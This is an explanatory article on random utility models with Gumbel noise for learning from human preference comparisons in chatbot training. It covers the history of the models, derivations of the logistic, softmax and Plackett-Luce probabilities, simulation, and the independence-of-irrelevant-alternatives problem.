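# Random utility models with Gumbel noise for learning from human preferences

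## Why a person's choice between two answers is treated as random

A random utility model is a statistical model of how people choose. In the model, each option has a fixed value, called its utility, that nobody observes directly. Each time a person judges an option, a random amount, called noise, is added to its utility, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. Psychologists developed the first such model in the 1920s to measure sensations and opinions, and economists later used the idea to forecast how people would travel. AI developers now use it to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, usually with noise that follows the Gumbel distribution, a single-peaked curve with a long right tail.

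In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training chatbots, Lambert describes two chatbots that were asked in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy rhyming couplets that end with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other wrote looser verse about a fish whose three-second memory makes every lap of the bowl feel new. There is no answer key for which poem is better. A reader could easily pick the couplets on Monday and the looser poem on Thursday, and ten readers could split six to four. A question that asks for the better of two answers to one prompt is called a comparison, and whoever chooses is the evaluator.

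Real evaluators do waver like this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember things about their users, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 73.9% when they had first rated one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it only "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected from random choices. The sample is small, and since the rating scale also offered "about the same", some of the 24 changes may be from a preference to a tie rather than to the other answer. Someone who picks an answer with probability p on each occasion, independently, repeats the choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting that to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so these participants behaved roughly as if they would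 favour one answer four times in five.

People's answers also vary more on some choices than on others. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), 404 people answered repeated moral scenarios over at least three sessions, and their answers were less stable on scenarios that involved more trade-offs and on those they found harder. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which followed how different people read the same pairs of chatbot answers, readers who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with one another more often. A random utility model produces this pattern because the same amount of noise overturns a close choice more easily than a lopsided one, whereas a fixed rate of careless clicking would not produce it.

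### How comparisons train AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of shaping a chatbot after it has learned to predict text, uses people's comparisons of answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people, then collect comparisons. In one example from the public dataset PRISM, the question was who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the evaluator preferred GPT-4's answer. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The reward model is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a score, and training pushes the scores of chosen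 answers above those of rejected ones. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model.

If one reader prefers the couplets and another the looser poem, no pair of scores can fit both choices. Treating choices as random removes this contradiction and also makes it possible to estimate how far apart two answers are. An evaluator who picks the first answer 95 times in 100 reveals a wide gap, and one who picks it 55 times in 100 reveals a narrow one, whereas a perfectly consistent evaluator would reveal only the order. The reward model needs the size of the gap as well as the order, and mistakes in it can grow later. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points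 out that when the final optimisation is strong, even a small gap in reward can shift a large share of the chatbot's output.

AI models now serve as evaluators too, since they are cheap and fast, and their verdicts also vary when the same comparison is repeated. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports repeated trials on 29 tasks with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, at a setting that leaves some randomness in their output. On average, the models changed their verdict on the same pair of answers about 14% of the time. The rate was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other on the median task, but it reached 46% and 56% on the worst tasks. A judge that gives consistent verdicts may also still disagree with people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge that could read the participants' stored memories predicted their clear preferences correctly only 59.6% of the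 time.

### Utility, noise and the highest total

Write u_A and u_B for the utilities of two answers, and e_A and e_B for the noise on one occasion. The evaluator picks A when

u_A + e_A > u_B + e_B, which is the same as e_B − e_A < u_A − u_B.

Suppose the couplets have utility 2 and the looser poem has utility 1. On Monday the noise is +0.3 for the couplets and −0.2 for the looser poem, so the totals are 2.3 and 0.8 and the person chooses the couplets. On Thursday the utilities are the same, but the noise is −0.6 and +0.7, so the totals are 1.4 and 1.7 and the person chooses the looser poem. Over many repetitions, the person chooses the couplets as often as the difference in noise, e_B − e_A, falls below 1. That is almost always if the noise is small, and about half the time if it is very large. The probability depends on the gap in utility relative to the spread of the noise. With independent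 Gumbel noise, it is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of that ratio.

The model assumes that all the randomness is in the totals (each answer's utility plus its noise) and that the evaluator always picks the answer with the higher total. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the 1927 paper from which the approach descends, Thurstone conceded that this assumption is probably not quite true when the two impressions are nearly equal, but he judged the error minor.

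### Three readings of the noise

The rule does not specify where the noise comes from. Researchers have proposed three explanations, which lead to the same equations but quite different interpretations of a fitted model.

The psychologist Thurstone attributed the noise to fluctuation in the observer. A person who compares the same two handwriting samples on successive occasions gives different judgements, so the impression a sample makes must vary. Thurstone called the spread of these impressions "discriminal dispersion" and expected it to be larger for ambiguous samples. On this view, each repetition is a new random draw, and asking the same person often enough recovers that person's utilities. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits this view well, since each participant judged answers to their own questions and the inconsistency must therefore lie within individuals. But the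 view requires the utilities to stay fixed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, models fitted to people's answers from different sessions were less similar the further apart the sessions were. This looks like a slow change in what people value, which fluctuation around a fixed point cannot describe.

Economists often attribute the noise to the analyst instead. In Train's account in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, a set of factors fully determines each choice, but the researcher observes only some of them, and the probabilities express what the researcher does not know. For example, a reader who has disliked couplets since being made to memorise them at school might pick the looser poem every time. An analyst who sees only the poems and the choice cannot predict that choice and has to treat the dislike as noise. Asking the same reader again would show no inconsistency, but asking about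 their taste in poetry would remove some of the noise. The amount of noise therefore depends on how much the analyst has recorded, as well as on the evaluator. The distinction between this account and Thurstone's is less clear when the unseen factor itself changes, as mood and tiredness do.

The noise can also stand for differences between people. Halpern and colleagues define the probability of preferring one answer to another as the chance that an evaluator drawn at random from the population prefers it. Each evaluator may be certain of their preference. McFadden (1976) noted in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that one person who redraws their utilities before each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different utilities, each of whom chooses once. This equivalence appealed to McFadden as an economist because every individual in the population can then be rational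 in the classical sense. It also suits AI training because most applications pool people into one model, as Koyejo observes in *Human Preference Models*. Thurstone had allowed the same step from one observer to a group, provided the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. When the group is split, pooling introduces error because the fitted utility can be a compromise that no member holds.

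Suppose 100 evaluators each judge the same pair of answers once, and 75 choose answer A. Each evaluator might have a 75% chance of choosing A, or 75 might always choose A and the other 25 always choose B. The data and the fitted model are the same in both cases, so one answer per person cannot distinguish them, however many people take part. Asking the same people again can, because evaluators whose choices fluctuate would repeat their first choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), while those with fixed choices would repeat it every time.

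Some variation fits none of these readings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference on which a model can reasonably train. They object that a random utility model does not distinguish this person from someone who has no preference and answers only because the task demands it, or from someone who responds to something irrelevant, such as the wording or the order of presentation. For instance, if the software shuffles the sides and nobody records the positions, an evaluator who always picks the answer on the left looks the same as one who chooses by tossing a coin. Some evidence supports the objection. In experiments on two datasets, they found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average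 ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The experiments used ratings rather than comparisons, but purely random error would tend to average out, and this inconsistency was skewed in one direction.

### Where the model came from

Thurstone's version had normally distributed noise. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the logistic version in 1952 while working on a different problem, how to rank items from paired comparisons. In their model each item has a positive score, and the chance that one item beats another is the first item's score divided by the sum of both scores. Halpern and colleagues trace work on the same model further back, to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived a formula that covers any number of options and is the same as Bradley and Terry's when there are two. He derived it from a single axiom, that the odds between two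 options should stay the same when others become available.

Neither derivation involves noise. According to McFadden, the economist Jacob Marschak proved in 1960, in *Binary Choice Constraints on Random Utility Indicators* and in joint work with H. D. Block, that every model of Luce's type can be derived from some random utility model, though the proof did not identify the noise. Anthony Marley found a simpler proof that constructs the noise explicitly, which Luce and Patrick Suppes reported in 1965. McFadden took the same approach in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974, and added the converse. If the noise on each option is independent and has the same distribution, Luce's formula for choices among several options holds if and only if that distribution is exp(−exp(−y)). McFadden called this the Weibull distribution, but it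 is now usually called the Gumbel distribution.

The economic version was soon tested on the BART railway in the San Francisco area. Before the railway opened, McFadden's team used surveys of individual travellers to predict that it would carry 6.3% of trips to work. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden later wrote in ACCESS Magazine that the result was partly right for the wrong reasons, because the model had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses. The accurate overall share therefore did not show that the model had correctly described how travellers chose.

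The logistic form entered AI training with *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Their evaluators compared short stretches of an AI agent's behaviour, not written answers, and the agent learned its reward from those choices. Reward models for chatbots later used the same form.

### What the practitioner has to decide

Anyone who fits such a model has to choose a distribution for the noise, such as the normal or the Gumbel. McFadden recommended the Gumbel partly because it makes the computation easy, which is not evidence that evaluators' noise has that shape. The modeler also has to choose a zero point and a unit for utility because, as Train puts it, utility has no natural level or scale. Adding 10 to every utility changes no choice, and neither does doubling all the utilities together with the noise. Thurstone used one specimen as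 the zero point and its dispersion as the unit.

A single noise scale, the number that sets the spread of the noise, may not suit everyone. Using one scale keeps the model simple, and it can still explain why people repeat strong preferences more reliably than slight ones, because a wider gap in utility has the same effect as less noise. But the evidence reviewed in *Dissecting the random component of utility* suggests that the spread is unlikely to be constant across people, or even within one person over time. The natural response is to give each evaluator a separate scale. A small scale would then mean that an evaluator is consistent, which doesn't make their judgements correct. Thurstone insisted in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, also from 1927, that the proportions in the model count similar judgements and not correct ones, so a reader with unusual but stable taste in poetry can be as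 consistent as a professor of literature.

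## Writing down the model and deriving the choice probability

The rule that an evaluator picks the answer with the highest total gives a probability only once the noise has a definite distribution. With Gumbel noise, the total for answer i is

U_i = u_i + s·e_i

where u_i is the answer's utility, s is the noise scale and e_i is a draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, which has location zero and scale one. The draws are independent across answers and occasions. From here on, e means this standard draw, so the noise itself is s·e.

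Research on training chatbots uses the same equation, but papers differ on whether the scale is constant. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives every annotator separate utilities but a common scale τ, which it sets to 1. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) lets the scale vary from prompt to prompt, since people may find answers to an unclear request harder to compare. Notation also varies. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* writes µ for 1/s, which many AI papers call the rationality parameter β. In *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023), however, β is the scale itself, so a programmer who confuses the two conventions will treat the most consistent evaluators as the noisiest.

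### The Gumbel distribution

For noise with scale s, the chance of a draw at or below x is

F(x) = exp(−exp(−x/s))

and the density, which is the slope of F, is

f(x) = (1/s)·exp(−x/s)·exp(−exp(−x/s)).

The density has a single peak at zero, drops steeply to the left, and tapers off slowly to the right. When s = 1, only 6.6% of draws fall below −1 and 0.06% below −2, but 12.7% exceed 2 and 1.8% exceed 4. The noise therefore sometimes gives an answer a large boost but almost never an equally large penalty.

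About 37% of draws lie below the peak, the median is 0.367s, and the mean is about 0.577s (the multiplier is Euler's constant). The variance is π²s²/6, or roughly 1.645s², so the standard deviation is about 1.28s. Doubling s doubles the curve's width without changing its shape. Every answer's noise has the same mean, so the mean cancels when the evaluator compares totals.

The Gumbel distribution is named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel and usually describes extremes, such as the highest level a river reaches in a year. Random Services, an online probability textbook, shows that it arises from the largest of n independent draws from the exponential distribution (the standard model of a waiting time). After subtracting ln n from that largest draw, the distribution of the result approaches the standard Gumbel distribution as n grows. This origin is no reason to expect evaluators' noise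 to have the same shape. The next section compares Gumbel noise with normal noise.

### Two answers

Let d = (u_A − u_B)/s, the utility gap measured in noise scales. To find the chance that the evaluator picks A, first suppose that A's draw is some known number x. Then A wins if

u_A + s·x > u_B + s·e_B, which is the same as e_B < x + d.

The cumulative distribution gives the chance of this directly:

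exp(−exp(−(x + d))) = exp(−exp(−d)·exp(−x)).

In reality x is random, so the next step is to average this chance over all values of x, weighting each by its density exp(−x)·exp(−exp(−x)):

P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−x)·exp(−exp(−x))·exp(−exp(−d)·exp(−x)) dx, for x from −∞ to ∞.

The integral looks awkward, but x appears in it only through exp(−x). Substitute t = exp(−x), so that dt = −exp(−x) dx. As x runs from −∞ to ∞, t runs from ∞ down to 0, and the minus sign turns the limits round. The factor exp(−x) disappears into dt and the two remaining exponentials combine:

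P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−t·(1 + exp(−d))) dt, for t from 0 to ∞.

The integral of exp(−kt) over that range is 1/k, which leaves

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/s)).

This is the logistic function evaluated at (u_A - u_B)/s, the utility gap divided by the noise scale. Multiplying top and bottom by exp(u_A/s) turns it into exp(u_A/s)/(exp(u_A/s) + exp(u_B/s)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with exp(u/s) as each answer's positive score.

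Heckman (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, works through the same integral with a separate location parameter for each option's noise, and finds that each location adds to that option's utility. If an evaluator favours whichever answer appears on the left by a fixed amount, the effect in this model is exactly that of a higher utility for the left-hand answer, and the curve stays logistic.

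If the noise on A has scale 2 and the noise on B has scale 1, the exponentials no longer combine and the means no longer cancel. With equal utilities, the last integral becomes ∫ exp(−t − t²) dt, which is about 0.546. The evaluator then prefers A, the answer with the noisier impression, in nearly 55% of comparisons, although neither answer is better. Thurstone expected ambiguous specimens to have more spread, so the assumption of a common scale within a comparison may not hold. The scale can differ between evaluators or prompts without causing this problem, because both answers in a comparison still have the same scale.

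### A check through the difference of two draws

The evaluator picks A when e_B − e_A < d, so the derivation implies that the difference between two independent standard Gumbel draws has the standard logistic distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The moment generating function of a random variable X, which is the average of exp(tX), provides a separate check, because two distributions are identical if their moment generating functions agree near t = 0.

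For a standard Gumbel draw, this function is Γ(1 − t), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. For the negative of a draw, it is Γ(1 + t). When independent quantities are added, their functions multiply, so the function for e_B − e_A is Γ(1 − t)·Γ(1 + t), for t between −1 and 1.

Let X be a logistic quantity and let p = 1/(1 + exp(−X)), so that exp(X) = p/(1 − p). Since p is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of exp(tX) is the integral of p^t·(1 − p)^(−t) from 0 to 1. This is the beta integral, which equals Γ(1 + t)·Γ(1 − t), so the two functions match. The variances also agree, since each of the two Gumbel draws contributes π²/6 and the logistic distribution has variance π²/3.

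The logistic density is symmetric about zero even though the Gumbel density is skewed. A researcher therefore cannot detect the skew in the noise from choices between two answers, however many they collect.

### Reading probabilities from the noise scale

In the goldfish example, the couplets have utility 2 and the looser poem has utility 1. With s = 1, the evaluator picks the couplets with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731. The table gives the probability of picking the better answer for other utility gaps and values of s.

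| Noise scale s | Utility gap 0.5 | Utility gap 1 | Utility gap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.993 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.622 | 0.731 |
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.525 | 0.550 |

The value 0.731 appears three times because the gap equals the scale in all three cells. We can learn only the ratio u/s from comparisons, and this limit matters when we fit the model.

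As s approaches zero, the probability that the better answer wins approaches 1, however small its advantage, while equal utilities still give 0.5. As s grows, the probability for every pair approaches 0.5, and when the ratio d is small, it is close to 0.5 + d/4. Utility differences still affect choices when s is large, but detecting them takes far more data. At s = 10 and a gap of 1, the better answer wins 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,500 comparisons of that pair to bring the 95% margin of error down to 2.5 percentage points.

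The relationship is simplest in log-odds. If p is the chance of picking A, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (u_A − u_B)/s.

An evaluator who picks A over B four times in five has odds of 4 to 1, so the utility gap is ln 4, or about 1.39 noise scales. Log-odds also add along a chain. If A beats B with probability 0.731 and B beats C with probability 0.731, each comparison has log-odds of 1, so A must beat C with log-odds of 2, which is a probability of 0.881.

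A group of evaluators need not obey this rule even if each member does. Suppose two evaluators have the same utilities, but one has s = 0.5 and the other has s = 2. If we pool their choices equally, the better answer wins 75.2% of the time when the utility gap is 1. A single logistic curve through that point would predict 90.2% for a gap of 2, but the pooled figure is only 85.7%. Because the evaluators have the same utilities, the error comes entirely from using one scale for both.

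Disagreement about the answers can be a more serious problem, because the logistic formula can then fail for the pooled evaluators even if it holds for each individual. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the pooled evaluators prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. Three equal groups with firm rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce these probabilities. Under the logistic formula, the log-odds are utility differences, which must add up to zero around any cycle. Here they add up to 3 ln 2, so no set of utilities can reproduce all three probabilities.

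### Three or more answers

With several answers, A has to beat every rival at once. Suppose again that A's draw is x. Each rival j falls short with probability exp(−exp((u_j − u_A)/s)·exp(−x)), and since the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the same substitution t = exp(−x) gives

P(A) = ∫ exp(−t·Σ_j exp((u_j − u_A)/s)) dt = exp(u_A/s)/Σ_j exp(u_j/s),

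where t runs from 0 to ∞ and both sums include A itself. This is the softmax formula, which converts any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1.

Bierlaire reaches it by a shorter route. The highest total among A's rivals is at or below x only if every one of them is, which has probability

exp(−exp(−x/s)·Σ_j exp(u_j/s)), summing over the rivals only.

The highest noisy utility among the competing answers j again has a Gumbel distribution with scale s, now centred on s·ln Σ_j exp(u_j/s). We can therefore treat these answers as a single answer with that utility and use the two-answer formula to get the choice probability. As Bierlaire stresses, this step works only if all the noise has the same scale.

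If we add a third goldfish poem with utility 0 and keep s = 1, the exponentials of the utilities 2, 1 and 0 are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents the formula for a population in which each member chooses once. Under that interpretation, 66.5% of readers choose the couplets.

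The odds of the couplets against the looser poem are still 2.718 to 1, as Luce's axiom requires. More generally, the odds between two answers are exp((u_A − u_B)/s) in any set that contains both. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices*, studied how far such odds can fall when the other options change. They obtained this exact value for Gumbel noise, but only lower bounds for exponential, uniform and normal noise. The constant odds depend on independent noise draws, so they poorly describe choices from a set that contains two nearly identical answers.

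### Full rankings

Evaluators sometimes put several answers in order instead of naming the best. In the random utility model, the ranking is the order of the totals, from highest to lowest. With Gumbel noise its probability is a product of softmax formulas, one for each place. For three answers,

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(u_A/s)/(exp(u_A/s) + exp(u_B/s) + exp(u_C/s)) × exp(u_B/s)/(exp(u_B/s) + exp(u_C/s)).

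This is the Plackett-Luce model, in which the first factor is the probability that A ranks first and the second is the probability that B beats C once A is removed.

The second factor is simple even though the evaluator made only one draw for each answer, and we can infer from A's win that the draws for B and C were probably not very high. *Leveraging Recursive Gumbel-Max Trick for Approximate Inference in Combinatorial Spaces* (2021) uses an equivalent formulation that explains why. Define T_i = exp(−U_i/s). A higher total means a smaller T, so the ranking orders the T values from smallest to largest. Each T_i has an exponential distribution with rate exp(u_i/s), so we can treat it as the time at which answer i arrives. Exponential waiting times have no memory: if B and C have not arrived when A does, their remaining waits have the same distributions as at the start. B and C therefore compete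 for second place as if from the start, with their original rates.

For the three poems with s = 1, the ranking that puts the couplets first, the looser poem second and the third poem last has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The reverse order has probability 0.090 × 0.269 = 0.024. Three of the six possible rankings put the couplets above the looser poem. Their probabilities are 0.486, 0.179 and 0.066, which add up to 0.731, the same as when only those two poems are compared. A researcher can therefore split rankings into pairs without changing the probability of any single pair, but the pairs from one ranking are not independent because they share the same noise draws.

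For noise distributions other than Gumbel, sorting one set of noisy scores and repeatedly choosing a winner with fresh noise generally give different probabilities. *Differentiable Random Partition Models* cites a 1977 result by the psychologist John Yellott that sorting independent noisy scores yields Plackett-Luce only if the noise is Gumbel with identical scales. Under Gumbel noise, the same formula applies to data collected by having an evaluator rank four answers in one sitting or pick the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on.

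### The expected highest total

The highest total over all the answers, including the eventual winner, is also Gumbel with scale s, by the argument about A's rivals. Its centre is s·ln Σ_j exp(u_j/s), and adding the mean of the noise gives

expected highest total = s·ln Σ_j exp(u_j/s) + 0.577s.

For utilities 2, 1 and 0 with s = 1, this is ln 11.107 + 0.577 = 2.98. The couplets alone have an expected total of 2.58. The two weaker poems add about 0.4 because one of them occasionally gets a high enough draw to win.

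| Noise scale s | Picks utility 2 | Picks utility 1 | Picks utility 0 | Expected highest total | Average utility of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 2.36 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 2.98 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 4.51 | 1.32 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions, and the source of the noise determines which one measures how well the evaluator has done. If the noise represents unrecorded tastes, the evaluator enjoys the full total of utility and noise, and gains more from having a choice when the noise varies more. If it represents misjudgement, the evaluator gets only the utility of the chosen answer, and the total is high only because the evaluator picked whatever looked best at the time.

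### Simulating choices

Simulation is a useful test of both the formulas and the code that fits them. To draw Gumbel noise, take a random number V, uniform between 0 and 1, and compute

noise = −s·ln(−ln(V)).

If V is uniform on (0, 1), then −s ln(−ln V) is a Gumbel draw with scale s, because it is at or below x exactly when V is at or below exp(−exp(−x/s)), which happens with probability exp(−exp(−x/s)). To simulate a choice, we add a separate draw to each option's utility and pick the option with the highest total.

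Suppose V is 2 for the couplets and 1 for the looser poem, and the uniform random numbers drawn for them are 0.30 and 0.80. With s = 1, the noise is −0.186 and +1.500, so the totals are 1.814 and 2.500 and the simulated evaluator picks the looser poem. With s = 0.5, the same random numbers give noise of −0.093 and +0.750, so the totals are 1.907 and 1.750 and the evaluator picks the couplets. In 10,000 simulated choices with s = 1, the couplets' share should fall between about 72.2% and 74.0% in 19 runs out of 20.

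Sorting the totals instead of keeping only the highest produces a full Plackett-Luce ranking in one step. *PLR* (2026) searches for good orders in which to show worked examples to a language model. It generates candidate orders by this sorting method because filling one place at a time is slow for large numbers of orders.

Leaving out the first minus sign in the code is an easy mistake to miss. It produces the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution, with the long tail on the left, which statisticians use for minimums. This has no effect on the probabilities with two answers, because the difference between two draws is symmetric either way, but it does change them with three. For utilities 2, 1 and 0 and s = 1, the best answer wins 70.2% of the time instead of 66.5%, and the worst wins 5.3% instead of 9.0%. A test of the simulator should therefore include at least three answers.

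## Choosing the noise distribution

Nobody observes an evaluator's noise, so the modeler has to pick its distribution on other grounds. Some of the usual arguments for the Gumbel distribution are about convenience, and others are about how people choose. Most of them are stronger when evaluators choose among several answers than when they compare two.

### Convenience

Gumbel noise makes the probability of every choice a simple ratio of exponentials. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that normal noise has no analogous formula. This matters little with two answers, because the difference between two normal draws is itself normal. The chance of picking A is then Φ((u_A − u_B)/(σ√2)), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which any statistics library can compute. With three or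 more answers, a computer has to approximate an integral for every choice, and do so again whenever training changes the utilities. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) gives the common justification that Gumbel noise approximates normal noise and is easier to handle mathematically.

Gumbel noise also makes utilities easy to fit. The software finds the utilities that make the observed choices most probable by minimising a loss. If the chosen answer leads by d noise scales, the choice adds ln(1 + exp(−d)) to the loss. This function is convex (it curves upwards everywhere), so the total loss has no false minimum where the software could get stuck. Normal noise also gives a convex loss, as does any noise with a log-concave density (one whose logarithm never curves upwards). Reward models lose this advantage because their utilities depend on the network's weights in a complicated way, and the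 loss is not convex in those weights.

The two losses differ more for surprising choices. If an evaluator misclicks and picks an answer whose utility is 8 noise scales below the other's, the logistic loss is 8.0, while the loss under normal noise, rescaled to match the logistic curve as closely as possible, is 13.6. At 12 noise scales, the losses are 12.0 and 27.7. Careless clicks therefore distort the fitted utilities more under normal noise.

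### The link to extreme values

*An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) notes, when introducing the logit model, that the Gumbel distribution arises as a limit for maxima, much as the normal distribution arises as a limit for averages. This supports using Gumbel noise only if judging an answer resembles taking a maximum.

Gumbel noise is plausible for some tasks. A reader who remembers a poem by its best line is taking a maximum over lines, so the noise could be roughly Gumbel. A reader who forms an overall impression is doing something closer to averaging, which suggests normal noise. Someone who checks a medical answer may judge it by its worst error, which is a minimum and leads to the mirror image of the Gumbel distribution. This gives different choice probabilities from the Gumbel only when there are three or more answers to choose from.

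Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gave another argument for Gumbel noise based on maxima, which requires no assumption about how impressions form. Suppose a person chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. It seems reasonable that the chance of taking coffee should not change if the person is instead offered k identical servings of each drink. If every serving gets its own independent noise, the person takes coffee when the highest of the k coffee totals exceeds every tea and milk total. The chance stays the same for all utilities and every k only if the largest of k noise draws has the same distribution as one draw, apart from a shift. Yellott proved that only Gumbel noise has this property.

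With normal noise, the standard deviation of the largest of ten draws is 59% of that of a single draw. Someone who picks coffee over tea 73% of the time would pick coffee about 85% of the time when offered ten cups of each. The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the noise is independent across identical cups. If identical cups share one draw, adding more cups doesn't change the choice probabilities, whatever distribution the noise has.

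### Yellott's theorem

Luce's choice rule is the softmax formula, with exp(u/s) as each option's positive score. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states the axiom behind the rule: the probability of choosing an option from a large set equals the probability that the choice falls in a smaller set containing it, times the probability of choosing it from that smaller set. For the three goldfish poems, with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and a noise scale of 1, the choice falls on one of the best two with probability 0.910. The couplets beat the looser poem with probability 0.731, and the product, 0.665, is the softmax probability of choosing the couplets from all three. When no choice between two options is certain, the axiom is equivalent to independence from irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between any two options stay the same whatever other options are available.

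Yellott's theorem identifies the noise that produces Luce's rule. It has these conditions:

- The evaluator picks the option with the highest total of fixed utility plus noise.
- The noise draws are independent and have the same distribution for every option, whatever the utilities.
- The difference between two draws has a continuous cumulative distribution that rises everywhere, so every change in a utility gap changes the probability and no choice is certain.
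- There are at least three options, and the experiment covers choices from every subset, including the pairs.

Under these conditions, the model agrees with Luce's rule for all possible utilities if and only if the noise has the cumulative distribution exp(−exp(−(ax + b))) with a > 0. This is a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/a. McFadden's earlier proof made an extra technical assumption about the noise, and Yellott showed that the assumption was unnecessary.

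The result that Luce's rule implies Gumbel noise assumes that the rule holds for all possible utilities. For example, three equally good answers each win a third of the time under any independent, identically distributed noise, which agrees with Luce's rule. A single set of choices that fits the rule is therefore weak evidence for Gumbel noise.

Choices between two options cannot identify the noise as Gumbel, because the noise affects them only through the difference between two draws. The Gumbel and its mirror image both make that difference logistic, and so does a distribution that R. G. Laha constructed in 1964. The formula for Laha's distribution fills at least a page, and Yellott thought no one would want to base a theory of choice on it.

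The characteristic function c(t) shows why. It is the average of exp(itX) for a random draw X, where i is the square root of −1, and it determines the distribution completely. The difference between two independent draws has the characteristic function c(t)·c(−t), which equals the squared magnitude of c(t). This product no longer contains the phase of c(t), which reflects skew. With three options, the differences e_B − e_A and e_C − e_A share the draw e_A. Their joint characteristic function is c(t₁)·c(t₂)·c(−t₁ − t₂), which keeps enough of the phase to recover the distribution's shape.

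To finish the proof, Yellott compared the Gumbel with any other distribution that gives the same choice probabilities for three options. The Gumbel's characteristic function is never zero, so Yellott could divide the other distribution's characteristic function by it. Once the two distributions have the same scale, the ratio h satisfies h(t₁)·h(t₂) = h(t₁ + t₂), and the only admissible solution is h(t) = exp(ibt). Multiplying by this factor adds a constant b to every draw, which changes no choice.

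Choices between pairs are enough to identify normal noise, which is an exception among common distributions. Harald Cramér's 1936 theorem implies that if the difference between two independent, identically distributed draws is normal, each draw is normal. In general, even choices among three options may not identify the noise distribution. In *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (1978), Yellott constructed two different noise distributions that no three-option experiment can tell apart. Their characteristic functions are zero over whole intervals, so the example does not affect the Gumbel result.

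The theorem is a good reason to use Gumbel noise if evaluators follow Luce's rule, but it does not show that they do. Because the Gumbel distribution is skewed, the model also departs from Luce's rule when evaluators name the worst answer instead of the best. Picking the lowest total of utility and noise is equivalent to negating the utilities and picking the highest total under mirror-image noise, which does not follow the rule. Luce showed in 1959 that the rule cannot hold for both best and worst choices if people use the same totals, unless all options are equally good. Yellott avoids this conflict by assuming that people negate the utilities but not the noise when they look for the worst.

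### What a copy does to the odds

Suppose evaluators choose answers A and B equally often, and someone adds a copy of B. All three answers have the same utility, so a model with independent, identically distributed noise predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time. But an evaluator who sees the copy as the same answer would still choose A half the time and split the other half between B and its copy.

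*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a chatbot that guesses a person's favourite pet from "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding the synonym should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog". An older version uses red and blue buses, and *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. The problem comes from assuming that the noise is independent across options, since independent normal noise gives the same one-third probabilities as Gumbel noise. The example is therefore not an objection to the logit model in particular, though people often present it that way.

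How much this matters for AI answers depends on what evaluators are asked. If they compare "dog", "cat" and "feline" two at a time and every pair ties, equal utilities fit the data exactly. The error appears only when someone uses those utilities to predict a choice among all three.

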